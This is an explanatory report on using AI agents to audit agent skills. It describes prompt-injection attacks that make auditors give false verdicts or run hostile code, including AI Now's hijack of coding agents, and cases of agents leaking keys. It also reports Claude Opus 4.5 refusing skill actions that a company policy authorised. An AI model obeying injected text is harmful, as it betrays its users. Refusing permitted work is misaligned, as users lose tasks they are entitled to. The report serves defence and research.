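# Using AI agents to audit other AI agents: how the auditor can be attacked, how to protect it, and what its verdict is worth

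## What an AI auditor of agent code is and why reading the code exposes it

An AI auditor of agent code is a language model that a company, marketplace or developer uses to judge whether software for AI agents is safe to install. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a file reader, a browser or a command line. Agent code means the programs, ordinary-language instructions, tool definitions and configuration that determine what the agent does.

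Much of this material comes from strangers. Developers download it from public catalogues as they would a software library, and users rarely read it in depth (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, *Skill-Inject*, 2026). Catalogues and vendors have begun to scan it automatically. The catalogue skills.sh publishes the findings of three outside scanners beside many of its entries (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, *SkillSecurer*, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers its enterprise customers a content scan for the packages their staff upload. Hostile authors can see that these scans exist, and can write material that targets the auditor as well as the eventual victim.

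### A skill and its two readers

One widely shared form of agent code is the skill, a package of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability and runs with the user's permissions. Anthropic devised the format and, as *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) records, published it as an open standard in December 2025. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in free text. Scripts, reference documents and templates may sit beside it. The running example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation is a harmless skill for handling PDF files. Cut down to two files, it looks like this:

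```
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md            name, description, instructions
└── scripts/
    └── fill_form.py    program that fills in a form
```

An agent loads the skill in stages. At start-up, only the name and description enter its context, the text the model works from. When a user asks for help with a PDF form, the agent opens SKILL.md, and the instructions join the context as guidance to follow. The agent runs the script, fill_form.py, from the command line and receives only the output, so the script's code never enters the context.

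The agent that uses the skill therefore never sees how the script works, so anyone who wants to check the script has to read it beforehand. Anthropic advises users to review every file in the folder, including images, and to look for network calls, file access or other operations that do not fit the skill's stated purpose. Its vetting checklist, *Skills for enterprise*, rates any script as a high concern because scripts run with full access to their environment. It gives the same rating to instructions to ignore safety rules or hide actions from the user. An auditor that follows this advice reads more of the skill author's text than an agent would in ordinary use.

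### Rules, readers and explorers

The simplest auditor is a rule-based scanner. It performs static analysis, which means it checks code against fixed rules without running it, and it reports any match, such as a suspicious command, a known bad address, or a telltale phrase. It always produces the same result for the same file, and text in the file cannot change its rules.

A language model can also audit an agent's code by reading the files and returning a verdict, usually with reasons. The detector that Mecca and colleagues built reads a static snapshot of the skill without running any of it and lists its findings, each with a category, a severity, an explanation and a quotation of the passage at fault.

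The most independent kind of auditor is itself an agent. It receives a task and tools, and chooses which files to open, what to search for and which commands to run. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes a review command that a developer types into a terminal. Claude then searches the codebase for possible vulnerabilities and explains what it finds. Zencoder's *AI Agent Survival Guide, Part 2* describes skills that a developer's own agent uses to check a repository before installation. The agent checks for outbound network calls and how the code handles secrets, looks up known vulnerabilities on the web, and presents a summary table within about a minute. The developer then decides whether to install the repository.

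Many products combine rules with an optional model, so researchers can measure what the model adds. Mecca and colleagues ran two of these products, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 345 skills that each contained a planted hostile instruction. They generated 180 of the skills and took the other 165 from Skill-Inject, a benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues. The table gives the share of planted instructions that each scanner located, which is a stricter measure than the share of skills it flagged for any reason.

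| Scanner | Generated skills, rules only | Generated skills, with Claude Sonnet 5 | Skill-Inject skills, rules only | Skill-Inject skills, with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 2% | 94% | under 1% | 79% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | 25–26% | 99% | 30–32% | 99% |

These figures are estimates, because a second model decided whether each finding matched the planted text. Human reviewers agreed with that model in 52 of the 64 cases they checked, and the gap is far too wide for the disagreements to matter much. The paper's own detector, which uses a model and no rules, located all 345.

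*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) also found that a model outperformed pattern rules, but its model did much worse than the one in the other study. Of the 141 skills in the test set, 21 were malicious. Strict pattern rules caught four of them, and a model judge caught between ten and twelve, depending on how the researchers selected the passages it saw. Neither raised a false alarm. The gap between the two studies probably comes partly from the models (Etteib and colleagues used the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and partly from a cautious threshold for flagging. In both studies, the hostile text was aimed at the agent that would later use the skill, so the figures show how well a model finds an attack on another agent, which is easier than finding an attack on itself.

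The model's role is to judge whether what a package does fits what it is for. Zencoder's scan of Shannon, an AI tool that tests software for security holes by attacking it, flagged a setting that switches off every permission prompt. A rule can match that setting, but whether it is dangerous depends on how the tool is used. Zencoder considers it reasonable when developers point the tool at their own applications on an isolated machine, and reckless when someone runs it on a laptop against a stranger's website. A rule can't make that distinction unless someone wrote it in beforehand.

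### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that someone puts in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted guidance. In direct injection, the user types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, a third party plants it in a document, web page or piece of code that an unsuspecting user then gives to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV asking the model for approval. An AI agent that audits a stranger's code faces the same risk, because the stranger can hide instructions to the auditor in the code.

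Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to fix by passing a visitor's input as a parameter. The database engine never interprets a parameter as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from a single sequence that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the file.

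Developers do label the parts of that sequence, for example as system instructions, user input or tool output, and they train the model to give these different levels of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether the labels govern how a model represents text internally. They put identical passages under different labels and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that a classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b. On average, the classifiers gave passages from the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed the labels and 85% when they relabelled the whole conversation as user input.

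The result depended almost entirely on the text's style rather than its label. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern for other roles and other models, so the evidence isn't limited to one conversation about gardening. Across 1,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This matters directly for an auditor because the files it opens are labelled as tool output, and that label affects how the model treats them less than their style does.

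Researchers have known about the missing boundary between instructions and data for some time. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning produced a reliable one without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the architecture. An ordinary model converts instructions and data into numbers in the same way, whereas ASIDE rotates the numerical representation of the data so that the two reach the model in different forms. This improves the separation but doesn't guarantee it. David C doubts that a guarantee is coming, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf.

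### Why a skill is harder than an email

Many defences depend on the fact that an instruction addressed to a model is out of place in an email or a web page. Some mark outside content as data, some train the model to ignore any instruction inside it, and some raise an alarm when an instruction turns up there. A skill, however, consists entirely of instructions that the agent installing it is supposed to follow. Schmotz and colleagues call the result an "instruction-instruction" conflict. The defender has to work out whether any of the instructions is bad, because their presence alone is no longer a warning sign.

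Etteib and colleagues tested an older defence, Attention Tracker, which looks for the shift in a model's attention when a new instruction appears among data. On skills it scored 0.564, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their measurements suggest that it did poorly because the legitimate instructions in a skill stand out from the padding, as the hostile one does. When they ranked the passages of each malicious skill by how much attention each drew from a small model, the planted passage was among the top ten in 95% of cases but came first in only 19%.

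An auditor that sees a skill's text but not the company's policy sometimes has to guess whether an instruction is harmful. An instruction to copy finished work to another server may be normal company practice or a leak, depending on what the company has authorised. Schmotz and colleagues wrote 41 of their test injections to be ambiguous in this way and paired each with two policies, one that permits the action and one that forbids it.

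Unlike the agent that will later use the skill, which must obey most of the package, the auditor can treat everything in the folder as evidence and obey none of it. In principle, this restores the separation between instructions and data. The advantage is limited because the auditor has to assess the instructions, so it cannot discard them or treat their mere presence as a warning, and its underlying model enforces the separation no better than any other model does. An injection also doesn't have to be a command. An author can falsely state that the code is safe or that somebody has already checked it, and a model may correctly handle the statement as data and still give it weight.

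### The reflexive problem

An AI auditor of agent code is a language model that checks the code for text that would make a language model act against its user. The auditor has to read this text to judge it, so the text can manipulate it too, even before anyone installs the skill, runs its scripts or grants the skill any permissions.

Conventional malware has to execute before it does harm, so a scanner can inspect it before it runs. Etteib and colleagues note that a hostile instruction works without the operating system executing anything, because it relies on the agent's tendency to follow instructions. An AI auditor has the same tendency, so reading a hostile instruction in the code can be enough to compromise it.

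The developer of Zencoder's scanning skills noticed this while writing them and called it a "recursive problem", because the scanning agent reads untrusted code while holding privileged tools, which exposes it to the kind of attack it is meant to detect. The skills reduce the exposure partly by isolating the scanning agents and keeping them from reading instruction files directly, but Zencoder says this does not eliminate the problem. Keeping the scanner away from the prose in those files also leaves a gap, since it is an obvious place for an injection, so Zencoder advises people to read the files themselves.

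Anthropic deals with the problem in *Claude Code Security Review*, which runs Claude over proposed changes to a repository, by advising users to review only trusted contributions. The documentation warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks". That limit is sensible for a tool that looks for colleagues' mistakes, but it doesn't suit an auditor of downloaded skills, which need auditing because their authors may be hostile.

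### A false verdict and a captured auditor

An injection can make the auditor report hostile code as safe (verdict manipulation) or use its tools and permissions on the attacker's behalf (auditor hijack).

Even a model with no tools is open to verdict manipulation, because the attack requires only that the auditor read and answer. The harm comes later, when someone believes the report and installs the skill. A hijack does its harm during the audit, and a correct verdict does not undo it. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute demonstrated a hijack on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that were assessing third-party code. To judge how bad a hijack could get, David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

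The two dangers need different safeguards. Taking away the auditor's network connection, credentials and command line limits the damage from a hijack but doesn't make the verdict more accurate. A second opinion may expose a false clean report, but it can't undo the theft of a password. The two dangers combine in a common arrangement where a pipeline automatically installs whatever the auditor approves, because an attacker can then get code installed by changing a single word of the verdict.

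Suppose that an agent with a command line audits the PDF skill, which comes from an unknown author. The skill's folder must first be downloaded. If an ordinary program does this, no model has read anything yet, so neither failure is possible at this step. If the agent does it, it may well read the catalogue entry or an introductory file along the way. The skill's author wrote those too, so reading them exposes the agent before the audit itself begins.

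Next the agent lists the files and opens SKILL.md. From then on, the author's text can influence both the verdict and the agent's next command. The agent then reads fill_form.py, including the comments, which don't affect how the program runs but do enter the model's context. An auditor without tools would stop reading here, and the only danger would be a manipulated verdict.

The agent then looks up a library that the script uses, opens a page that the instructions mention, and perhaps runs the script. An attacker could redirect any of these tool calls, and every page the agent fetches adds text from outside the folder. Anthropic warns that such external content may contain malicious instructions and may change over time. A page that was harmless during the audit can therefore be malicious by the time the skill's user reaches it.

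The auditor's last step is to write the report. In the design by Mecca and colleagues, every finding must quote the passage it concerns, and the software discards any finding whose quotation does not occur in the skill. This protects well against invented problems but not against omitted ones, because a clean report contains no quotations to check. Quotations also carry the skill author's words to the next reader, and if that reader is another model, an injection in the quoted text may also affect that model. Zencoder's skills treat scan reports as untrusted for this reason.

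Some code authors already write for AI reviewers. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's threat-intelligence team found scripts on its hosting platform with comments addressed to these reviewers. One script had thousands of such lines in several languages.

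## Deciding what the audit has to establish

An audit should not aim for a verdict of "safe", because that word covers several findings that need different evidence. Schmotz and colleagues tested the simplest form of this verdict by having seven models read skills and answer yes or no to whether they would recommend using each one. The models recommended 88–99% of the clean skills and 4–35% of those with a planted instruction.

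The researchers then added a company policy that authorised the planted action, which made "yes" the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of these skills, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 68%. In one refusal, Opus 4.5 called the policy itself an attempted injection. Someone who received only the "no" could not tell whether the model had found a dangerous action or doubted that the company had approved it.

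### Four questions in place of one

An auditor can do better by asking four separate questions: what the code can do, whether that matches its stated purpose, whether it contains accidental flaws, and whether there is evidence of intent to harm.

For the PDF skill, the auditor can answer most of the capability question from the folder. It lists the files that fill_form.py opens, the programs it starts, the addresses it contacts, and the actions that SKILL.md tells the agent to take. The auditor can do this without forming an opinion about the author. If the script downloads more code when it runs, the skill can do whatever that code does.

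The auditor then compares the list with the skill's description. A skill that fills in PDF forms has to read one PDF and write another, but it has no obvious use for the user's passwords. A scanner that examines only the code cannot make this comparison. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, concludes that detection requires a model to reason about a skill's task, code and instructions together.

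A flaw can do as much damage as an attack. If fill_form.py mishandles a file with an unusual name, someone other than the author may be able to exploit it. The usual response to a flaw is to tell the author and wait for a fix, whereas evidence of malice calls for removing the skill and warning other users.

Intent is the hardest of the four to establish, and some evaluations allow for uncertainty about it. SkillTrustBench, a benchmark included in the survey by Mecca and colleagues, sorts its 5,520 cases into normal, suspicious and malicious. Lin and Yu (2026) found that attackers could lower the warning rate by disguising deliberate harm as ordinary insecure code. An auditor should therefore rate a flaw by the harm it could do, without waiting for proof that it was deliberate.

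Some publishers already divide the work similarly. NVIDIA, for example, evaluates its own skills in three tiers before release. Each tier tests something different and can run without the others.

### Malicious skills in the wild

To count malicious skills on public registries, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, first released in February 2026) lists six behaviours, including credential theft and hidden functionality. It classes a skill as malicious if the skill shows at least one of them and its implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug.

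The researchers collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched the files for fixed patterns and used GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions in the prose, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox containing fake credentials, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.

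Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 762, comparing each skill's documentation with its recorded behaviour. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought that was at least probable. This left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection, and the registries have since removed them all. Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox was a poor guide to intent, because most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security functions, such as penetration-testing utilities, which attack a system to find its security holes, and password managers.

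The 157 confirmed skills are a minimum. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 93.2% of that sample contained dormant triggers, code that waits for a condition the sandbox did not meet. If that rate held for all 4,130 and every skill with a dormant trigger were hostile, the total would be about 4,000, or 4% of the collection. The researchers call these skills "dormant malware" but left them out of the confirmed total because the sandbox never triggered the suspected behaviour.

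Other counts are far higher than 0.16%. An earlier study, which Liu and colleagues cite, found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, and Cisco's Skill Scanner rated 10.7% as critical. Those figures cover capability and possible flaws, whereas the 0.16% counts only skills that met a strict standard of proof for malicious intent. The count also depends on the registry. Tencent (2026) reports that in a single incident in late January 2026, attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub, a marketplace that Liu and colleagues did not sample.

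Liu and colleagues found two main types of malicious skill. The 110 skills they call data thieves download and run code from elsewhere, and many also harvest credentials. Another 16 are agent hijackers, which override the agent's instructions to control what it does. Eight skills combine both methods. The researchers labelled 632 vulnerabilities across the 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, so an auditor that reads only the scripts would miss most of the evidence.

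In 115 of the skills (73.2%), the researchers found functions that nobody could have inferred from the public description. They consider comparing a skill's documentation with its behaviour the most productive single check. The high share partly results from their definition, which counts hidden functionality as one of the six behaviours that make a skill malicious. It still supports asking about a skill's purpose separately from its capability.

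A single actor accounts for 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonates a different brand, but all share the same 26 lines of text. The study's averages therefore describe this one campaign as much as malicious skills in general. A scanner that recognised the shared text would catch more than half of the dataset but could still miss every agent hijacker.

### When one instruction has two right answers

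An auditor can list everything a skill does and may still not know whether the skill should do it. Skill-Inject, the benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, contains 202 pairs, each combining a planted instruction with an ordinary task. In 76 pairs, the instruction is harmful in any setting, such as one that deletes the user's files. The other 126 use instructions whose harm depends on context, and each of these instructions comes with two opposite policies. One such instruction tells the agent to back up every presentation it edits to a central server, which is correct if the company has approved that server and a leak if it has not.

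The table shows how often agents carried out these context-dependent instructions. An agent that applied the policy perfectly would score 100% in the "permits" column and 0% in the "forbids" column.

| Model | No policy | Policy permits the action | Policy forbids the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 58% | 75% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 60% | 53% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 22% | 7% |
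| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 1% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 86% | 57% |

Of the eleven models compared, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the widest gap between the two policies, at about 30 percentage points. Opus 4.5 carried out fewer of the authorised instructions than of the forbidden ones. Schmotz and colleagues suspect that the insistent wording of the permitting policy made the model more cautious, and the alternatives they tried did not reliably help. The figures therefore reflect the policies' wording as well as the models' ability to interpret them.

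Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, ran 139 Skill-Inject cases on a later selection of models. Agents attempted the planted action in 52.5% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 36.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.2% with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. A general security policy of 48 rules lowered the rate for Sonnet 4.5 to 26.6%. A warning that named the exact action, which no real defender would know, lowered it only to 23.0%.

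Claude Sonnet 5.5 is more suspicious of skills but still vulnerable. In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) tested it on 25 Skill-Inject tasks with script-based attacks in the benchmark's style. The harm occurred within two attempts in 44.7% of cases, even though the agent inspected the added code in about half of the runs. Their own, stronger attack succeeded in 71.8% of cases. Comparing these rates with the earlier ones would not show whether models have improved, because Hao and colleagues chose different harms and allowed a second attempt.

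Recent models do much better against ordinary prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports another benchmark in which attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The models and tests differ, but the contrast is consistent with attacks through skills being harder to resist, because an agent has good reason to follow most of what a skill tells it.

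### An attack tool and an office helper

The capability, purpose and intent of Shannon, the penetration-testing agent that Zencoder scanned, are fairly clear, but whether to install it is still an open question. It switches off permission prompts, can take up to 10,000 steps before it stops, and passes the user's environment variables, which often contain secret keys, to the browser it controls. These powers fit its purpose, since nobody could approve thousands of actions by hand. The developers publish the code and don't try to hide the settings.

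When Shannon attacks a hostile site, the site's pages could inject instructions into Shannon, which has an unrestricted command line. A hijacker would find little worth stealing on a disposable machine with temporary credentials, but could reach the owner's files and keys on a laptop. An auditor that sees only the repository can describe both outcomes but can't tell which one applies.

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an example of the reverse problem in a script from Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The script helps run LibreOffice, a free office suite, in sandboxes that may block a type of local connection LibreOffice uses. It works around the block by making LibreOffice load an extra library at startup. Malware uses the same technique to insert code into other programs, and Trail of Bits finds it hard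 to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious.

A comment in the script explains the workaround. When Trail of Bits ran Cisco's scanner on the skill, the scanner's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the issue as low severity, and a fixed rule rated it as medium. The workaround is legitimate but flawed, because the script loads a library it finds in a temporary folder without checking it. Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" describes that result well. With separate answers, the audit would record an unusual capability that fits the stated purpose, a real weakness and no evidence of malice.

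Trail of Bits attributes the model's low rating to the explanation in the script. That explanation was true, but the firm also got a hostile skill past the same scanner by falsely describing the network the skill was meant for.

### What the auditor cannot find out

In both examples, the deciding fact lies outside the folder. Shannon's code doesn't show which machine a future user will choose. The office script contains a claim that some sandboxes block the connection, but no proof of it. Trail of Bits says only that Anthropic's hosted agent "most likely" needs the workaround, and much of the reassurance comes from knowing who published the skill. An auditor can often establish what an instruction does without being able to verify the setting that makes it right or wrong.

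The person who commissions the audit has to state where the skill will run, what data it can reach and which outside servers the company has approved, because the auditor can't get these facts from the code, however carefully it reads. The skill's author may describe the setting too, but that description is one of the claims the audit has to check. If any of these facts is still missing, the auditor should make its finding conditional ("acceptable only on an isolated machine") or answer "cannot tell".

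An auditor can still be useful without information about the setting. Fujinuma and colleagues placed a second model between Sonnet 4.5 and its skills to filter out suspicious instructions. The filter had no information about the user's task, but it cut the rate of attempted attacks from 36.0% to 12.9%, and the agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before. However, the experiment counted every planted instruction as an attack, so it doesn't show how many authorised instructions such a filter would remove.

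### One item, one version or the whole collection

The audit also needs a precise definition of what is being audited. A skill's name is not specific enough, because the contents can change while the name stays the same. Liu and colleagues found a malicious copy of a legitimate presentation skill that differed from the original by three added lines out of 487. Those lines made the agent secretly upload the user's files. Someone who had approved the original could easily have mistaken the copy for it.

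A verdict should therefore apply to one exact version of every file in the folder. The auditor can identify that version by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Trail of Bits advises users to pin dependencies to specific versions so that no update arrives unnoticed. A marketplace can also compare skills with one another. Liu and colleagues argue that a simple similarity check at submission could have stopped the 85 brand impersonations, because they all used one template.

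Even an audit of an exact version of a skill can miss harm that arises only when the skill is used with others. One skill might gather sensitive files into a folder for a plausible reason, and another might send that folder's contents to an outside server. *ColluSkill* (Zeng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) split each of 200 malicious tasks across three skills, and six scanners that examine one skill at a time let through an average of 96.0% of these sets.

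ChainGuard, a scanner built by the same researchers, examines a new skill together with everything the user has already installed. It extracts each skill's instructions, inputs, outputs, tools, permissions and triggers, then looks for links between skills, such as a file that one writes and another reads. It checks both directions because the new skill may be at either end of a link. It then assesses whether the linked steps form a harmful workflow. It ignores chains that don't involve the new skill, so an unrelated problem elsewhere in the collection cannot cause a rejection.

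| What ChainGuard examined | Attacks remaining | Harmless workflows allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New skill alone | 69.0% | 99.7% |
| New skill with installed skills | 22.5% | 99.5% |

Giving ChainGuard information about the installed skills reduced the number of attacks it missed by about two-thirds, with almost no effect on harmless workflows. It still missed more than a fifth of all the attacks. The researchers had refined the attacks against the six other scanners, so an attacker who could query ChainGuard itself might do better. Its false alarm rate is 0.5%, but a larger share of its alerts will be false when malicious combinations are rarer.

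With this approach, the verdict applies only to a particular user's collection of skills. A marketplace can audit individual skills, but it doesn't know what each user has installed, so users have to check combinations at installation and again after any update.

### A sample audit brief

Suppose a company's finance team wants to install the PDF skill, and nobody at the company knows its author. The company, not the author, writes the following brief for the auditor.

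| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Item and version | The pdf-processing folder, with SKILL.md and scripts/fill_form.py. The company recorded a hash of each file at download. The findings apply to this version only. |
| Stated purpose | To fill in PDF forms when the user asks. This is the author's claim. |
| Setting | Finance staff will run the skill on their laptops with their normal permissions. The forms contain suppliers' bank details. The company has approved no outside server to receive them. |
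| Already installed | A spreadsheet skill, and an email skill that can send attachments. |
| Capability | List every file the skill can read, change or delete, every program it can start and every address it can contact. Include actions that SKILL.md tells the agent to take. Quote the relevant lines. |
| Match with purpose | Identify any capability that filling in a form does not require. Identify any capability that the description leaves out. |
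| Accidental flaws | Could an unusual form or file name make the script do something its author did not plan? Rate each flaw by the harm it could do in this setting. |
| Evidence of intent | Report any disguised code, any instruction to keep something from the user and any text addressed to a reviewer. Do not treat a flaw alone as proof of malice. |
| Combinations | Could the email skill send out a file that this skill writes? Could either installed skill trigger this one, or this one trigger either of them? |
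| Missing facts | List any fact that would change an answer and that neither the files nor this brief can settle. |
| Form of the report | Answer each question separately, with evidence. Use "cannot tell" where it applies. Do not give an overall verdict of "safe"; the company will decide whether to install the skill. |

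## Confining the auditor before it reads the code

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reported that two coding agents, when asked to review a third-party library for security problems, could be led to run a hostile program in the library. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5. Both were in a mode that runs a command without asking if a classifier rates it as safe. The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed something wrong with the files, but the agent still ran the program.

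AI Now told both vendors, although attacks of this kind fall outside their disclosure policies. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. The Hacker News (2026) noted that users had no patch to wait for, because AI Now attributes the weakness to the agents' design rather than to a particular version. It also noted that nobody had reported the attack in real use, and that users had to switch these modes on themselves. In August, however, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

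Anyone who audits a stranger's code with an agent therefore has to limit what a hijacked agent could do.

### Why the limits come first

These limits have to be in place before the model reads anything. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. It shows that injections add no leaks, whatever the attacker writes, if at the first untrusted read a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Any leak that remains would also occur in an agent that follows the same plan but never obeys injected text.

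An auditor should lose its credentials and network access before it sees any part of the skill, even the list of files, because the skill's author chose the file names and could have put hostile text in them. If an agent reads hostile text, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, it can send the secret before the tools are locked. Locking them after it reads the hostile text but before it reads the secret is still too late if the agent started with anything sensitive in its memory, because it can send that instead.

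The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys it, and that the attacker sees what the agent sends but not exactly when. It also requires every read and every tool call to pass through the monitor. The result covers data leaks but not other damage, such as a deleted file, and it doesn't apply to agents that choose each step as they go, such as Claude Code and Codex.

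### What each safeguard prevents

The company should run each audit on a machine that holds no other work, then delete the machine. If hostile code runs there, it has no other work to damage and doesn't survive until the next audit. The company also has to delete the agent's memory, because some agents keep notes between sessions, and an instruction that gets into those notes could affect the audit of a different skill. Deleting the machine afterwards doesn't limit what the agent can reach during the audit.

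The auditor needs a read-only copy of the skill's folder and nothing else from the disk. Read-only access prevents it from altering the files, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions, so the hash the company recorded at download still matches what the auditor read. Read-only access doesn't keep anything secret, so the copy must not include private files.

Credentials removed from one tool's environment can still be readable through another tool. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub action, which runs Claude automatically on activity in a code repository, could expose secret keys when it processed hostile text. Anthropic had put the action's shell commands in a sandbox and removed the secrets from it, but the file-reading tool worked outside that sandbox. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft reported the problem.

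One of the exposed keys was for calling Claude. Any auditor that uses a hosted model needs such a key, but the model doesn't need to be able to read it. A separate program can hold the key and pass text to and from the model. Microsoft also advises companies to give each workflow its own key with the fewest possible permissions, and to watch for unusual use.

Without a network connection, a hijacked auditor can't send data out or fetch more instructions. Some audits need a connection, for example to look up known vulnerabilities, and a common compromise is to allow only a short list of addresses. Data could still leave through any address on the list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data. For vulnerability lookups, a local copy of the database would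 remove the need for a connection.

The model that reads the code should not be able to run anything, since AI Now's attack depended on that ability. Taking away the command line may not be enough, because some tools that appear only to read can also start programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `find`, a standard command for locating files, which can run code on every file it finds. The paper recommends replacing it with a tool that can only search. To observe the script's behaviour, the company can run it on another machine, without the reading model.

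Coding agents also load certain files as configuration when they start in a folder, including settings and standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md. In a downloaded repository, a stranger wrote these files. ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers* describes three flaws, since fixed, that the security firm Check Point found in this mechanism. In some cases, opening a malicious repository was enough to run commands or expose keys before the user had agreed to trust it. AI Now's researchers also got variants of their attack to work through standing-instruction files, and they suspect that agents treat these files more leniently than others.

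The auditor should therefore start in an empty folder that the company controls, and receive the repository as material to examine. The same applies to skills. If someone puts the PDF skill in the auditor's own skills folder, the auditor loads its description and treats it as a skill it can use. Keeping the skill out of that folder prevents this, but the model still reads the same text later as evidence.

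Finally, the company should treat the report as untrusted. A hijacked auditor may have written it, and even a sound report may quote text written by the skill's author. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) discusses the risk from a component outside the sandbox that reads the agent's output. If that component turns the output into commands, the attack gets out of the sandbox without breaking it. Links and images in a report can also leak data, because the reader's software may contact an outside server to load them, so plain text is safer.

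### Containers, virtual machines and built-in sandboxes

The disposable machine can be a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files, processes and network settings but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host. It starts quickly, but a flaw in the kernel or the container software can let hostile code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code that takes over that kernel must still break through the layer separating the machine from the host. Lightweight virtual machines, called micro-VMs, start faster than ordinary ones. Google's gVisor adds a protective layer between a container and the host's kernel. Tallam and Miller point out that gVisor and micro-VMs contain the damage from hostile code but do not address the misuse of functions the sandbox permits.

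Coding tools also have their own sandboxes. These are the easiest to switch on, but the user has to check what they cover, as the gap Microsoft found shows. AI Now cites two vulnerabilities disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026, CVE-2026-25725 and CVE-2026-39861. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that letting an agent run commands freely inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

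If the auditor has any tool that might run a program, a virtual machine is the better default for auditing a stranger's code. The coding tool's own sandbox can add another layer inside it. If the model can only receive text and reply, a container may be enough, because it mainly has to guard against bugs in the software that unpacks and reads the files.

### Letting one model read and another component act

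A single agent that reads hostile text and has useful tools remains a risk in any sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that avoid or restrict this combination. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

The design that best fits an audit is the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A privileged model has the tools and never sees the text. An ordinary program passes limited information between them. For the PDF skill, the work could go as follows:

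1. A program downloads the folder, records its hash and numbers the files and lines.
2. The company fixes the plan. It decides which questions the reader will answer and what may happen after each answer.
3. The reader receives the files and the questions. It fills in a form with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each question, and gives the numbers of the lines that support the answer.
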